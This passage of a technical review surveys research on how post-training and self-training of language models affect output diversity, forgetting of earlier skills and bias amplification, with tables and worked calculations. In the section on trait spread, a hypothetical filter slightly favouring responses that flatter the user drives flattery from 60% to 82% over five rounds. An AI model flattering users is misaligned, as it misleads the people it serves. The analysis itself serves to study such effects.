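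The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this format might make their answers uniform. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each response, so the model went straight to its answer. They conclude that variety did not recover and that the loss therefore lies in the weights.

Their scores support this conclusion for most tasks but not for summarisation. For the finished Think model, SBERT diversity doubled on Reddit posts, from 0.161 to 0.323, which is close to the pretrained model's 0.353. It also rose from 0.091 to 0.220 on one set of news articles and from 0.092 to 0.167 on another. But the summaries got worse. On the first set of news articles, the share of summaries that a GPT judge preferred to the reference fell from 98% to 50%, so some of the recovered variety may be in the mistakes. On the other 12 tasks,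 diversity rose by less than 0.05 or fell.

The researchers removed the reasoning text before measuring diversity, so their results concern only final answers. A model that reaches the same answer through 16 different lines of reasoning would still appear to lack variety.

### What Olmo 3 suggests about self-generated text

RL-Zero is the only branch that trained solely on its own samples after pretraining, and it lost the least variety. The largest losses came from SFT on text that other models had written. If self-generated text were the main cause of narrowing, one would expect RL-Zero to have lost the most.

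But RL-Zero also changed the model much less. Its versions scored between 50% and 61% on GSM8K, compared with 56% for the pretrained model, 80% for the finished Instruct model and 93% for the finished Think model. In story writing, RL-Zero kept all of the pretrained model's diversity, but a judge preferred its stories to the pretrained model's only about half the time. None of its rewards concerned stories, so training put little pressure on the model to write them differently. The finished Think and Instruct models lost 63% of their diversity in stories but won 97% of comparisons with the pretrained model.

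Comparing models with similar accuracy removes part of this problem. The next table uses MATH algebra, and its last column gives SBERT diversity among correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Diversity among correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained | 48% | 0.119 |
| RL-Zero, mathematics reward | 49% | 0.119 |
| Think after SFT, reasoning switched off | 56% | 0.058 |
| Instruct after SFT | 56% | 0.110 |
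| Instruct after DPO | 51% | 0.067 |
| Instruct after reinforcement learning | 71% | 0.057 |

The third and fourth rows come closest in the study to a controlled test of the data. Both models answer without reasoning and are equally accurate, and the model in the fourth row is the one in the third after further SFT on broader data. That extra training nearly doubled the diversity of correct answers. GSM8K and MATH geometry show the same pattern. The test is imperfect because the Think model was not trained to answer without reasoning, and the two datasets differ in content as well as in number of sources.

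The last two rows show that the training method affects diversity too. DPO reduced diversity among correct answers by about 40% while accuracy fell. Reinforcement learning on the model's own samples then raised accuracy by 20 points and reduced diversity only slightly. But on GSM8K it nearly halved diversity among correct answers, from 0.137 to 0.074, while raising accuracy by three points.

RL-Zero's high diversity over all outputs can also be misleading. One version, trained for longer with a programming reward, solved 66% of HumanEval problems per attempt, compared with at most 18% for the pretrained model. Its diversity over all outputs was 0.439, slightly above the pretrained model's, but its diversity among correct programs was only 0.071, below the finished Instruct model's 0.091. This was the only case where reinforcement learning alone produced a large improvement, and the correct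 answers were about as uniform as those of the other branches.

The branches differ in their tasks, rewards and amount of training, and all come from one model family. None includes SFT on the model's own samples, so the study doesn't directly test raw self-training or rejection sampling. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model on the same prompts for the same number of steps, one on its own correct answers and the other on another model's.

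### SFT moves variety towards that of its data

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) explains why SFT can either raise or lower variety. It measures how uniform a model's responses are by their collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to a prompt are the same. This is Σ p², or 1 minus the Simpson diversity used earlier. The ratio of the model's collision probability to that of the distribution it is learning is 1 if the two are equally varied, and above 1 if the model is too uniform.

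Suppose the target gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Distribution | A, B, C | Collision probability | Ratio to the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.460 | 1 |
| Model that is too flat | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.345 | 0.75 |
| Model that is too sharp | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.665 | 1.45 |

Over many training runs, the average gap between the model's collision probability and the target's is

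variance + Σ b² + 2 Σ p b

where p is an answer's probability in the target, b is the model's average error for that answer, and the variance is the total variance of the model's probabilities between runs. The first two terms are never negative, so they push the model towards uniformity. The third can be positive or negative. In the example there is no variance and Σ b² is 0.065 for both models, but the third term is −0.18 for the flat model and +0.14 for the sharp one.

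If a model trains on its own unfiltered samples and fits them without bias, b is zero and only the variance remains. The resampling model produced the same loss. With other data, the outcome depends on where the model starts and how varied the data are.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap in collision probability between target and model cannot exceed the square root of KL(target‖model), the divergence that SFT minimises. A model that learns its data well enough must therefore match the data's variety. But the guarantee is weak for open-ended prompts. If a target has 100 equally likely responses, its collision probability is 0.01. At a divergence of only 0.01 nats, the bound would still allow the model's collision probability to reach 0.11, about the same as for nine equally likely responses.

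In practice, the match can be much better than the guarantee. The researchers fine-tuned four small Gemma and Qwen models on answers to three large opinion surveys, with each prompt containing a demographic description and a question. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 training answers, the median was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Small datasets sometimes made the match worse. On the General Social Survey, Qwen3.5-2B started close to the human level, rose to a ratio of 2.22 with little data, and then recovered with more.

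They also fine-tuned the models on human solutions to programming problems and compared the structure of the resulting programs. Before training, the two Qwen models wrote programs that were more varied than the human solutions, while the two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Training moved all four models closer to the human level.

These results are compatible with the narrowing that Dang and colleagues observed during long SFT. Training stopped early for the survey models, whereas Dang and colleagues continued for ten epochs on one dataset. A matching ratio also does not measure which answers a model gives, since swapping the probabilities of A and C would leave the collision probability unchanged.

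This account fits both the fall in Olmo 3's variety after SFT on two teachers' reasoning and its recovery after SFT on broader data. It also implies that SFT restores human variety only if the training data contain it, because a model that perfectly learns a uniform teacher's output will be equally uniform.

### One source or several

If narrow data cause lost variety, then mixing text from several models should help. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested this with Dolly, a dataset of about 15,000 questions with human-written answers. They made new versions with answers generated by either one Llama model or four models from different developers, repeating this for small, medium and large models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B on every version, but Llama-3.1-8B only on the human answers and the two small-model versions.

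When the single source was the model being trained, the experiment also tested raw self-training. The table shows average perplexity on unseen human-written answers (lower is better).

| Answers used for training | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 8.33 | 5.94 |
| The model's own | 11.04 | 5.86 |
| Four models of similar size | 6.88 | 4.42 |
| Human | 4.34 | 3.68 |

Self-training made the smaller model worse at predicting human text but hardly affected the larger one. Training on answers from four models helped both. The larger model also did better with answers from four models than from one when those models were much smaller or much larger. Training on human answers had an advantage because the test answers came from the same dataset.

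The smaller model became worse at predicting human text only when it was trained on its own answers, even though these were by far the most predictable training text for it. Their median perplexity was 1.3, compared with 2.6 for other models' answers and 7.0 for human ones. This is evidence against the view that familiar text is the safest to train on. Sampling may explain part of the result, since Schaffelder and Gatt generated all the answers at a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p of 0.9, which favours common responses.

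Perplexity on human text also does not measure variety of output. On the measure closest to variety of meaning, the models did not differ significantly, with the 8B model scoring 0.957 after self-training and 0.953 after training on four sources. That measure compared answers to different questions, so it could easily fail to detect repetition across answers to the same question. Within single answers, the 8B model's wording became slightly more repetitive after self-training, but its repetition stayed about the same after training on four sources.

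Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that adding source models also changes the style of the answers and the kinds of training the source models have had. Their experiment therefore supports using several models but cannot show that the number of models causes the benefit. One of the added models might have done just as well alone.

### A preference for typical text

Olmo 3's RL-Zero branch kept most of its variety, while the summarisation models that Kirk and colleagues trained with RLHF lost most of theirs. Both trained on their own samples. One difference is that RL-Zero used an answer key, which gives all correct answers the same score. The summarisation models used a reward model trained on human preferences, which scores some acceptable responses higher than others.

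Human preferences may also favour responses that are already common. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this typicality bias. According to Skobelev and colleagues' summary of the finding, annotators tend to prefer responses that are more likely under base models, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more preferences would not remove the bias, because a reward model that predicted them perfectly would reproduce it.

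A simple calculation shows how a small bias could have a large effect. Suppose the learned reward is a response's quality plus α × log p, where p is its probability before reinforcement learning. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal model gives each response a probability proportional to

p^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality/β).

The first factor is sharpening, as in the theory of Huang and colleagues, except that here it comes from the annotators. If two responses are equally good but one is four times as likely as the other, it becomes 16 times as likely when α and β are both 0.05. With the same α and β = 1, it would become only 4.3 times as likely.

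Kirk and colleagues used a penalty weight β of 0.05 in their main experiments, so even a slight typicality bias could have mattered. But they also tried values from 0.01 to 1, and stronger penalties reduced variety per prompt, whereas the formula predicts that they would preserve it. Their training may have stopped far from the optimum, or something else in RLHF may have caused much of the loss.

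Typicality bias could also affect DPO, which learns from preferences without a separate reward model and has the same form of optimum. That would be consistent with the loss of variety in the Instruct branch of Olmo 3, where DPO made correct algebra answers more alike without making them more frequent. However, some of the preferences in that branch came from GPT models, and these preferences may not reflect a bias found in human annotators.

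## Is it familiar wording or fresh sampling that prevents forgetting?

Method and data are also hard to separate in research on forgetting. Masking the improbable tokens in human-written answers protected models about as well as training them on their own answers, which suggests that familiar wording prevents forgetting. A rival account is that forgetting depends on how far training moves a model's output probabilities from the base model's. On this account, reinforcement learning causes little forgetting because it uses on-policy data, sampled from the current version of the model, which keeps that distance small.

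Familiar wording and fresh sampling can each explain much of the evidence, because training on familiar text also tends to change a model less. The two explanations differ most over correct answers sampled once from the base model, which are familiar but stop being fresh once training has changed the model.

### Two peaks and two directions of KL divergence

In theory, SFT might seem to cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because it minimises forward KL, which heavily penalises a model for missing any common part of the target. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL, which penalises such gaps much less.

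In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues tested this intuition with bell curves. In their target distribution, a peak at −3 holds three quarters of the probability and represents old knowledge, while a peak at 3.5 holds the rest and represents a new task. They trained simple models until overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, then measured how much overlap with the old peak the models had lost.

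A model with a single peak has to lose old knowledge to learn the new task. It lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL, as the intuition predicts. But a model that started with two peaks, at −3.5 and 0.5, lost 0.12 under forward KL and almost nothing under reverse KL.

The difference comes from where the samples are drawn. Under forward KL, the training samples come only from the new peak at 3.5, just as a fine-tuning dataset usually covers only the new task. The model's peak at 0.5 is much closer to these samples than its old peak at −3.5, so training shifts probability from the old peak to the one at 0.5. Under reverse KL, the samples come from the model. Those near −3.5 already fit the target fairly well and cause little change, while those near 0.5 move that peak towards 3.5.

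Reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when Chen and colleagues moved the new target further from the model's nearest peak. They argue that real language models resemble the two-peak case because these models can already produce many kinds of response.

### Distance from the base model as a predictor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured how forgetting relates to distance. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained many models with different settings, using either SFT or reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new task and old ones. Performance on old tasks barely changed as models learned through reinforcement learning, but with SFT it fell as performance on the new task rose, most sharply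 in mathematics.

Other models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, wrote the SFT answers for mathematics and chemistry, so these comparisons changed the source of the answers as well as the training method. Still, the losses seem to go beyond answer format. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared how the models internally represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a measure where 1 means the same structure, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94, while an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56.

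To look for a predictor of forgetting, they used a small image classifier that could be trained hundreds of times. Its old task was to classify pictures of clothing. Its new task was to name any digit with the same parity as a handwritten one, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. A curve based on KL(base‖trained), measured only on the digit task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and runs with SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. KL(trained‖base) explained 93%, while measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL(base‖trained) explained 71%.

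When a question has several correct answers, models that always answer it correctly can be very different distances from the base model. The base model in the earlier example gives correct answer A 40% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. The table shows KL(trained‖base) for three trained models that are always correct.

| Trained model | Distance from the base model |
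| --- | --- |
| A 80% of the time, B 20% | 0.69 nats |
| Always A | 0.92 nats |
| Always B | 2.30 nats |

SFT can lead to any of the three distributions, depending on the answers in its dataset. Filtering the base model's own samples for correctness gives the first, and Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that no other perfectly accurate distribution is closer to the base model.

In the digit task, this closest distribution could be calculated for each picture. The classifier forgot less after SFT on labels drawn from that distribution than after reinforcement learning, even though the labels did not come from its current version. This is strong evidence, at least in a small network, that fresh sampling reduces forgetting by keeping the model close to its starting point, and that it is not necessary if the labels already do so.

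They also prove that reinforcement learning converges to the closest perfect model under certain conditions. The proof assumes that each round completely or almost completely refits the model to the filtered samples. With the small updates used in practice, the more common correct answer can instead displace the others, as the earlier analysis of REINFORCE showed. But always answering A adds only 0.22 nats to the minimum distance, so a model can lose variety among its correct answers while staying fairly close to the base model.

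### Why a model's own correct answers may not be enough

Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the base model's filtered samples caused more forgetting than the very small amount we would expect if filtering gives the closest perfect distribution. They trained models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles in three ways: SFT on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's correct answers, SFT on the base model's own correct answers, and GRPO. For the second method, they sampled five answers to each question and kept all the correct ones.

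The table gives results for their two smallest models. Each cell shows the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points, followed by KL(base‖trained) on the trained task, in nats.

| Model and trained task | Base model's correct answers | Larger model's correct answers | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instructions | 6.9, 52.4 | 26.2, 61.1 | 1.6, 2.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, knowledge | 34.6, 39.3 | 28.9, 48.4 | 0.3, 4.1 |
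| Llama-3.2-1B, arithmetic | 25.3, 796.7 | 24.2, 1,254.7 | −0.6, 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instructions | 3.0, 25.0 | 6.2, 47.8 | 0.6, 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, knowledge | 14.0, 3.0 | 11.9, 9.2 | 0.5, 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, arithmetic | 19.5, 896.1 | 29.5, 846.6 | 0.9, 34.9 |

Training on the base model's own answers caused less forgetting than training on the larger model's in three cases and more in the other three. This is hard to explain by familiarity alone, since a model's own answers should usually be more predictable to it than another model's.

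Replacing the samples regularly made a large difference. Chen and colleagues had two Qwen models generate new answers at the start of each epoch, then trained them on the correct ones. On the trained task, the models were at least as accurate as with SFT on the larger model's answers, and they forgot little or nothing. The samples don't have to be perfectly fresh. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run also worked fairly well, with slightly less learning and slightly more forgetting than GRPO.

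The theory and the experiment probably differ because a few samples poorly represent a full distribution. Five answers are a tiny fraction of what a model could write in response to a question, and training on them repeatedly makes those particular answers more likely. The average update from a fixed dataset is zero only once the model has matched the dataset, whereas the average update from fresh samples shrinks as accuracy improves. If every sample is correct, the filter removes nothing and the updates average to zero, as they do for any unfiltered samples at temperature 1.

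#### Reconciling the two sets of results

These results seem to conflict with the earlier experiments by Wu, Tam and colleagues, in which Llama 3 8B did not get worse at other tasks after training on its own correct solutions. Several differences could explain this:

- **Learning rate.** Chen and colleagues used a rate of 10⁻⁴ for their smaller models. A tenfold reduction made the base model's own answers less harmful, but accuracy on the trained task did not catch up even with more epochs. Wu, Tam and colleagues also found that a much lower rate prevented most of the damage from human text.
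- **Gain on the trained task.** Masked human text, the method that Wu, Tam and colleagues proposed, raised scores on the trained task by at most 8% of their starting values. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, GRPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's arithmetic accuracy by 60 percentage points. A method can more easily avoid forgetting if the model has little to learn.
- **Baseline.** Wu, Tam and colleagues compared self-generated text with human text that often made models worse even at the trained task. Chen and colleagues compared it with GRPO, which caused almost no forgetting.
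- **Amount and choice of data.** Wu, Tam and colleagues' Python dataset had 374 problems, and they kept only the most predictable correct solution to each. Chen and colleagues used at least 10,000 questions per task and kept up to five answers to each.

A direct test would compare forgetting in three copies of the same model, one trained on masked human text, one on fixed samples from the base model and one on regularly replaced samples, once all three reached the same accuracy on a difficult task. None of these experiments made this comparison, so the evidence does not show that self-generated text is generally safe or that it always causes severe forgetting.

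The results also weaken the claim that distance on the trained task determines forgetting. Across all the models, methods and tasks Chen and colleagues compared, the correlation between this distance (KL) and forgetting was only 0.52. With GRPO, Llama moved 70.6 nats on arithmetic without forgetting anything. With SFT on its own correct answers, Qwen moved only 3.0 nats on general knowledge but lost 14.0 points on other tasks. Differences in answer length may explain part of this, because KL adds up over the tokens of a response. But even within one task, general knowledge, both models moved less when trained on their own answers than on the larger model's, yet forgot more.

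### Negative examples and selective updates

Unlike SFT, which only imitates examples, reinforcement learning with GRPO also makes below-average answers less likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal say that Lai and colleagues credit these negative examples with preventing forgetting.

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven image-question datasets in sequence. By the end, accuracy had fallen from each task's best level by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. On MMMU, a general test with images, SFT lowered the score from 52.1% to 40.1%, while GRPO raised it to 54.2%. However, the SFT runs used a learning rate ten times that of the GRPO runs. SFT also learned some tasks better, scoring 62.2% on questions about medical images versus 41.3% for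 GRPO.

The June 2026 version of the paper emphasises selective updates more than negative examples. GRPO's reward does not change the model when all sampled answers to a question get the same score, as when the model always gets the question right or always gets it wrong. SFT pushes the model towards the reference answer in both cases.

To test the role of negative examples, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared four methods on chemistry questions. GRPO and a version of REINFORCE both used fresh samples, but GRPO trained on correct and incorrect answers, while REINFORCE trained only on correct ones. SFT and SimPO used fixed data, SFT with only correct answers and SimPO, a preference method, with incorrect ones as well. REINFORCE caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while SimPO's results were similar to SFT's, so fresh sampling mattered more than negative examples. However, SimPO's incorrect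 answers came from another model, so the test does not show the effect of the base model's own mistakes.

Chen and colleagues also tried REINFORCE, which lacks GRPO's comparison between answers. After an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned general knowledge, its accuracy on other tasks fell by 38.5 points with SFT but did not fall with REINFORCE or GRPO. After instruction training, it fell by 27.8 points with SFT, 7.7 with REINFORCE and 3.4 with GRPO. Arithmetic training with REINFORCE caused no forgetting, but it raised arithmetic accuracy by only 7.5 points. In most cases, removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference.

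These tests are evidence against negative examples being the main cause, but they do not rule out selective updates. With rewards of 1 and 0, REINFORCE also makes no change when every answer is wrong, and its updates cancel out on average when every answer is right, so both methods are selective in this sense.

Leaving out questions that the model cannot answer is not enough to prevent forgetting, because SFT on the base model's correct answers also leaves them out and still causes forgetting. Lai and colleagues found that removing such questions before reinforcement learning increased forgetting from 2.3 to 4.5 points. Their explanation would have predicted little change or less forgetting, although the filter also removed questions that the model might have learned to answer later.

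### Self-distillation as a way to learn tasks in sequence

Many datasets contain example answers but no way to score new ones, which rules out ordinary reinforcement learning. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) used an on-policy form of context-guided self-distillation for such data. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student that also sees an example answer.

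For this to work, the teacher has to perform well while staying close to the base model. On tool-use problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% without an example and 100% with one. The example contains a correct answer, so the perfect score is unsurprising, but the reasoning was also sound in all 50 responses the researchers inspected. The teacher was 0.68 nats from the base model, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT.

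When the researchers trained one model on three skills in sequence, self-distillation largely preserved the earlier skills, whereas with SFT each skill declined once training on the next began. Self-distillation also helped a reasoning model learn from medical answers that included no reasoning, raising its accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7%. SFT shortened the model's responses and reduced its accuracy to 23.5%.

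Self-distillation also taught new facts, which familiar text alone cannot do. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trained a model on questions about natural disasters that occurred after its training data ended. After self-distillation, it answered 89% of test questions entirely correctly, compared with 80% after SFT. On questions that required it to use the facts indirectly, the scores were 98% and 80%. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found that self-distillation on a model's own answers taught it very little about recent news. One possible reason is that Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues had far more training text about each fact, with a question set about five times as long as the source articles.

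The method depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On chemistry questions, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat it by four points with 7 billion parameters and by seven with 14 billion. It took about four times as long as SFT. Student models also copied phrases such as "Based on the text..." when they had been given no text. The researchers struggled to turn an ordinary model into one that reasons at length with it.

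### When self-distillation forgets

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, applied the related self-distillation method of Hübotter and colleagues to mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. With a fixed teacher, self-distillation raised the score on AIME competition problems from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. After all four stages, the self-distilled model's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, below the starting score of 48.9%. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category.

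The two studies used different baselines, which may explain some of their apparent disagreement. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues compared self-distillation with SFT, while Wang and colleagues compared it with GRPO. Self-distillation could cause less forgetting than SFT but more than GRPO.

A moving teacher can pass errors back to the student. When the teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student after each step, the model collapsed during the four-task sequence. In a separate run on mathematics, Wang and colleagues instead updated the teacher only once every ten steps. This raised the AIME score from 34.4% to 55.0%, although the teacher moved about as far over each ten steps.

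Wang and colleagues also prove that self-distillation can move a model further from the base model than a given success rate requires. The closest model with that success rate keeps the original ratios between correct answers, but a teacher that has seen one answer may favour it. In the earlier example, a demonstration of the rarer answer B raised its probability from 0.10 to 0.50 and lowered that of wrong answers from 0.50 to 0.10, while A stayed at 0.40. This puts the teacher 0.64 nats from the base model. A model that was also correct 90% of the time but kept the four-to-one ratio of A to B would be 0.37 nats away. The proof concerns distance, so it implies more forgetting only if greater distance causes forgetting.

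#### How much the source of samples matters

In *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) trained two models on five tasks, in 1,200 runs. They varied whether the student or the teacher wrote the responses, how quickly the teacher followed the student, and the direction of the KL divergence. Two of the tasks contradicted what the models had already learned. One required arithmetic in base nine, where 8 + 1 is written as 10.

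Whether the student or the teacher wrote the responses made very little difference to forgetting, with a median gap of less than one percentage point. But on the contradictory tasks, using the teacher's responses increased learning by a median of 8 points. A student that keeps answering in base ten may never produce the text where the teacher's corrections would help most.

This result counts against the strongest version of the on-policy account, because a model can train on responses it did not write and forget no more than if it had trained on its own. But the teacher was a copy of the same model and supplied probabilities for all possible tokens, so the result does not show that ordinary SFT on another model's answers would cause as little forgetting.

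Letting the teacher follow the student improved learning up to a point. When the teacher followed at the fastest rate tested, with forward KL and teacher responses, Qwen's accuracy on every task was no better than before training. For the same amount of learning, self-distillation caused less forgetting than SFT in 17 of 20 comparisons with Qwen and 14 of 20 with Ministral, the other model. SFT usually produced the most learning, but its highest scores on new tasks came with losses of 3 to 21 points on general benchmarks.

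### Change on the trained task and change elsewhere

On-policy distillation can use a separate teacher instead of one that sees extra information. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) varied this teacher while still training the student on its own fresh samples. They trained pretrained Qwen models on mathematics with SFT or reinforcement learning, then used each trained model as a teacher for a new copy of the original. Each cell below shows the change in mathematics accuracy followed by the average change on seven other benchmarks, in percentage points.

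| Starting model | SFT | Reinforcement learning | Student of the SFT model | Student of the reinforcement-learning model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +9.8, −4.5 | +6.5, +0.2 | +2.2, −2.7 | +6.2, −0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | +14.9, −2.9 | +10.0, +0.7 | +8.9, −2.2 | +10.8, 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.0, −2.8 | +14.1, +0.8 | +13.0, −4.1 | +14.2, +0.8 |

All the students learned from their own freshly sampled responses, but those with SFT-trained teachers still forgot, so fresh sampling did not protect them from the effects of their teachers' training.

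Xu and colleagues also measured how much the models' predictions changed, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint. Reinforcement learning changed Qwen2.5-7B's predictions by 0.041 nats on mathematics and 0.003 on other tasks, with no forgetting. Distillation from the pretrained Qwen3-8B changed them by 0.006 on mathematics and 0.010 on other tasks, and accuracy on those other tasks fell by 2.7 points. A large change on the trained task can therefore be harmless if predictions on other tasks change little.

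Across methods, forgetting was more consistently associated with change on other tasks than with change on mathematics. This is partly expected, since a model cannot lose accuracy on a task without changing its answers. Measuring change on other tasks is also less convenient for developers, who would need to know in advance which abilities to monitor.

Unfamiliar wording still mattered, but it affected learning more than forgetting. The SFT-trained teachers tended to begin with words such as "Okay" and "Alright", which the students rarely used. When Xu and colleagues ignored the teacher's feedback on the first token, the students' mathematics accuracy rose by an average of 3.4 points across five models. Accuracy on other tasks changed by at most 0.5 points in any model.

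## When self-training strengthens existing biases and habits

A model that stays close to its base version keeps that version's faults as well as its abilities. Training the model on its own responses can also make a fault more common, depending on which responses enter the training data and how the model learns from them.

### When a trait spreads

Let b equal 1 if a response has some trait, such as flattering the user, and 0 if it does not. Let w be the response's weight in the training data, for example its chance of passing a filter. If E stands for the average over the model's responses, the trait's rate before training is E[b]. A model that learned the weighted data exactly would then show the trait at a rate of E[wb]/E[w]. The change is

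E[wb]/E[w] − E[b] = (E[wb] − E[w] × E[b]) / E[w] = Cov(w, b) / E[w].

The covariance, Cov(w, b), is positive if responses with the trait tend to get more weight and negative if they tend to get less. Biologists use the same expression in the Price equation to describe natural selection.

Without a filter, every response has the same weight, so the covariance is zero and the trait's rate stays the same on average, as derived earlier.

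A filter that slightly favours a trait has a large effect over many rounds of training. Suppose 60% of a model's responses flatter the user, and a filter accepts 50% of these but only 40% of the rest. The accepted flattering responses make up 30% of the original set and the other accepted responses make up 16%, so the rate of flattery rises to 65%. Each round multiplies the odds of flattery by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, and after five rounds the rate is 82%. Under the same filter, a trait that starts at 1% reaches only 3% after five rounds, but 47% after 20.

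The filter can strengthen a trait it does not measure. If longer programs pass a set of unit tests slightly more often than shorter ones, training on the programs that pass will make the model's programs longer. Sampling settings also give some responses more weight than others. For a trait that depends on one choice between two tokens, sampling at a temperature of 0.9 would raise a rate of 60% to 61% after one round of training and to 67% after five.

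The rule covers only selection. Real networks do not reproduce their training data exactly, and their errors can also change how common a trait is.

### Data feedback loops

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied models whose outputs end up on the internet and then in the training data of later models. In their example, a dataset contains photographs of women in healthcare who could be nurses or doctors, and people have labelled two thirds of them as nurses. A model that samples its labels in these proportions keeps the share at two thirds, but one that always gives the more probable label labels them all as nurses, and the next model learns from those labels.

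They also prove a limit on how far such a loop can drift. Suppose each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model, and a single round of training moves the model's bias at most δ away from that of its training data. The bias then never moves further from the human level than

δ × (m + k)/m.

A rough argument gives the same result. In the long run, models have labelled a share k/(m + k) of the data. That share carries the previous model's drift B, and training adds δ, so the drift settles where B = B × k/(m + k) + δ. Solving this gives B = δ(m + k)/m, which is 2δ if models label half of the new data and 5δ if they label 80%.

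Taori and Hashimoto tested whether training on model-generated labels amplifies gender bias, using imSitu, a set of labelled photographs of people doing various activities. For activities where 60% to 80% of the labels were female (about 70% on average), the first model, trained only on human labels, already predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, that figure was 95% when models labelled half of the new data and 97% when they labelled 80%. Most of the exaggeration therefore came from the first round of training, before any feedback. Predictions for activities with mostly male labels shifted towards men in the same way.

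With language models, the method of generating text strongly affected the results. GPT-2 completed sentences, many of them toxic, and its completions made up 80% of the new data in each round. With top-p sampling, the share of toxic completions was 14.5% both at the start and after 13 rounds, and the average number of quotation marks rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. With beam search, which favours the most probable text, the average number of quotation marks rose from 2.5 to 5.7, but toxicity fell to 11.5%. The human text was more toxic than the first model's completions, and beam search amplified that difference.

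### Fairness collapse

Proskurina and colleagues looked for a similar loop in a language model trained on its own unfiltered text. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. They then had the model generate new biographies at a temperature of 0.9 and trained on the output, repeating this for five rounds. In the seeded version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography, so it wrote about half of the text. In the few-shot version, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples. Each round, they either kept training the same model or restarted from an earlier one. As a control, they kept training a model on the human biographies.

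The table shows how unequally the models recognised the professions of men and women. Each figure is the square root of the average squared gap between men and women across professions, in percentage points. The pretrained model's figure was 10.3.

| Further rounds | Human text | Seeded, same model | Few-shot, same model | Seeded, restarted | Few-shot, restarted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
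| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | not tested | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

The gap widened in the first round with all four synthetic versions but not with human text, so further training alone does not explain the increase. In the third column, the gap later returned almost to its starting level. By then the model's accuracy at recognising professions had dropped from 80% to 72%, and its MMLU score was 24.6%, about what guessing among four options would give. The gap probably narrowed because the model had become worse at recognising everyone's profession.

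Some individual professions changed a lot. When the pretrained model had to choose between "attorney" and "paralegal", it recognised male and female attorneys about equally often. The gap in favour of men was 20 points after training on human text and 49 points after five rounds of seeded training. For nurses, the gap in favour of women grew from 9 to 43 points over the same five rounds. But the gap fluctuated widely for some professions. For physicians, it was 5 points in the third round, 44 in the fourth and 12 in the fifth, so small differences between the averages mean little.

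Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before general ability declines. The first seeded round supports this, because the gap widened by 2.7 points while the MMLU score hardly changed. But when the gap peaked in the fourth round, the MMLU score had already fallen from 42.1% to 33.8%. The score fell almost as far, to 34.6%, when the model was trained on human text, so most of the decline in general ability did not come from synthetic data. The likelihood gap between men's and women's biographies grew about as much with human text as with synthetic text.

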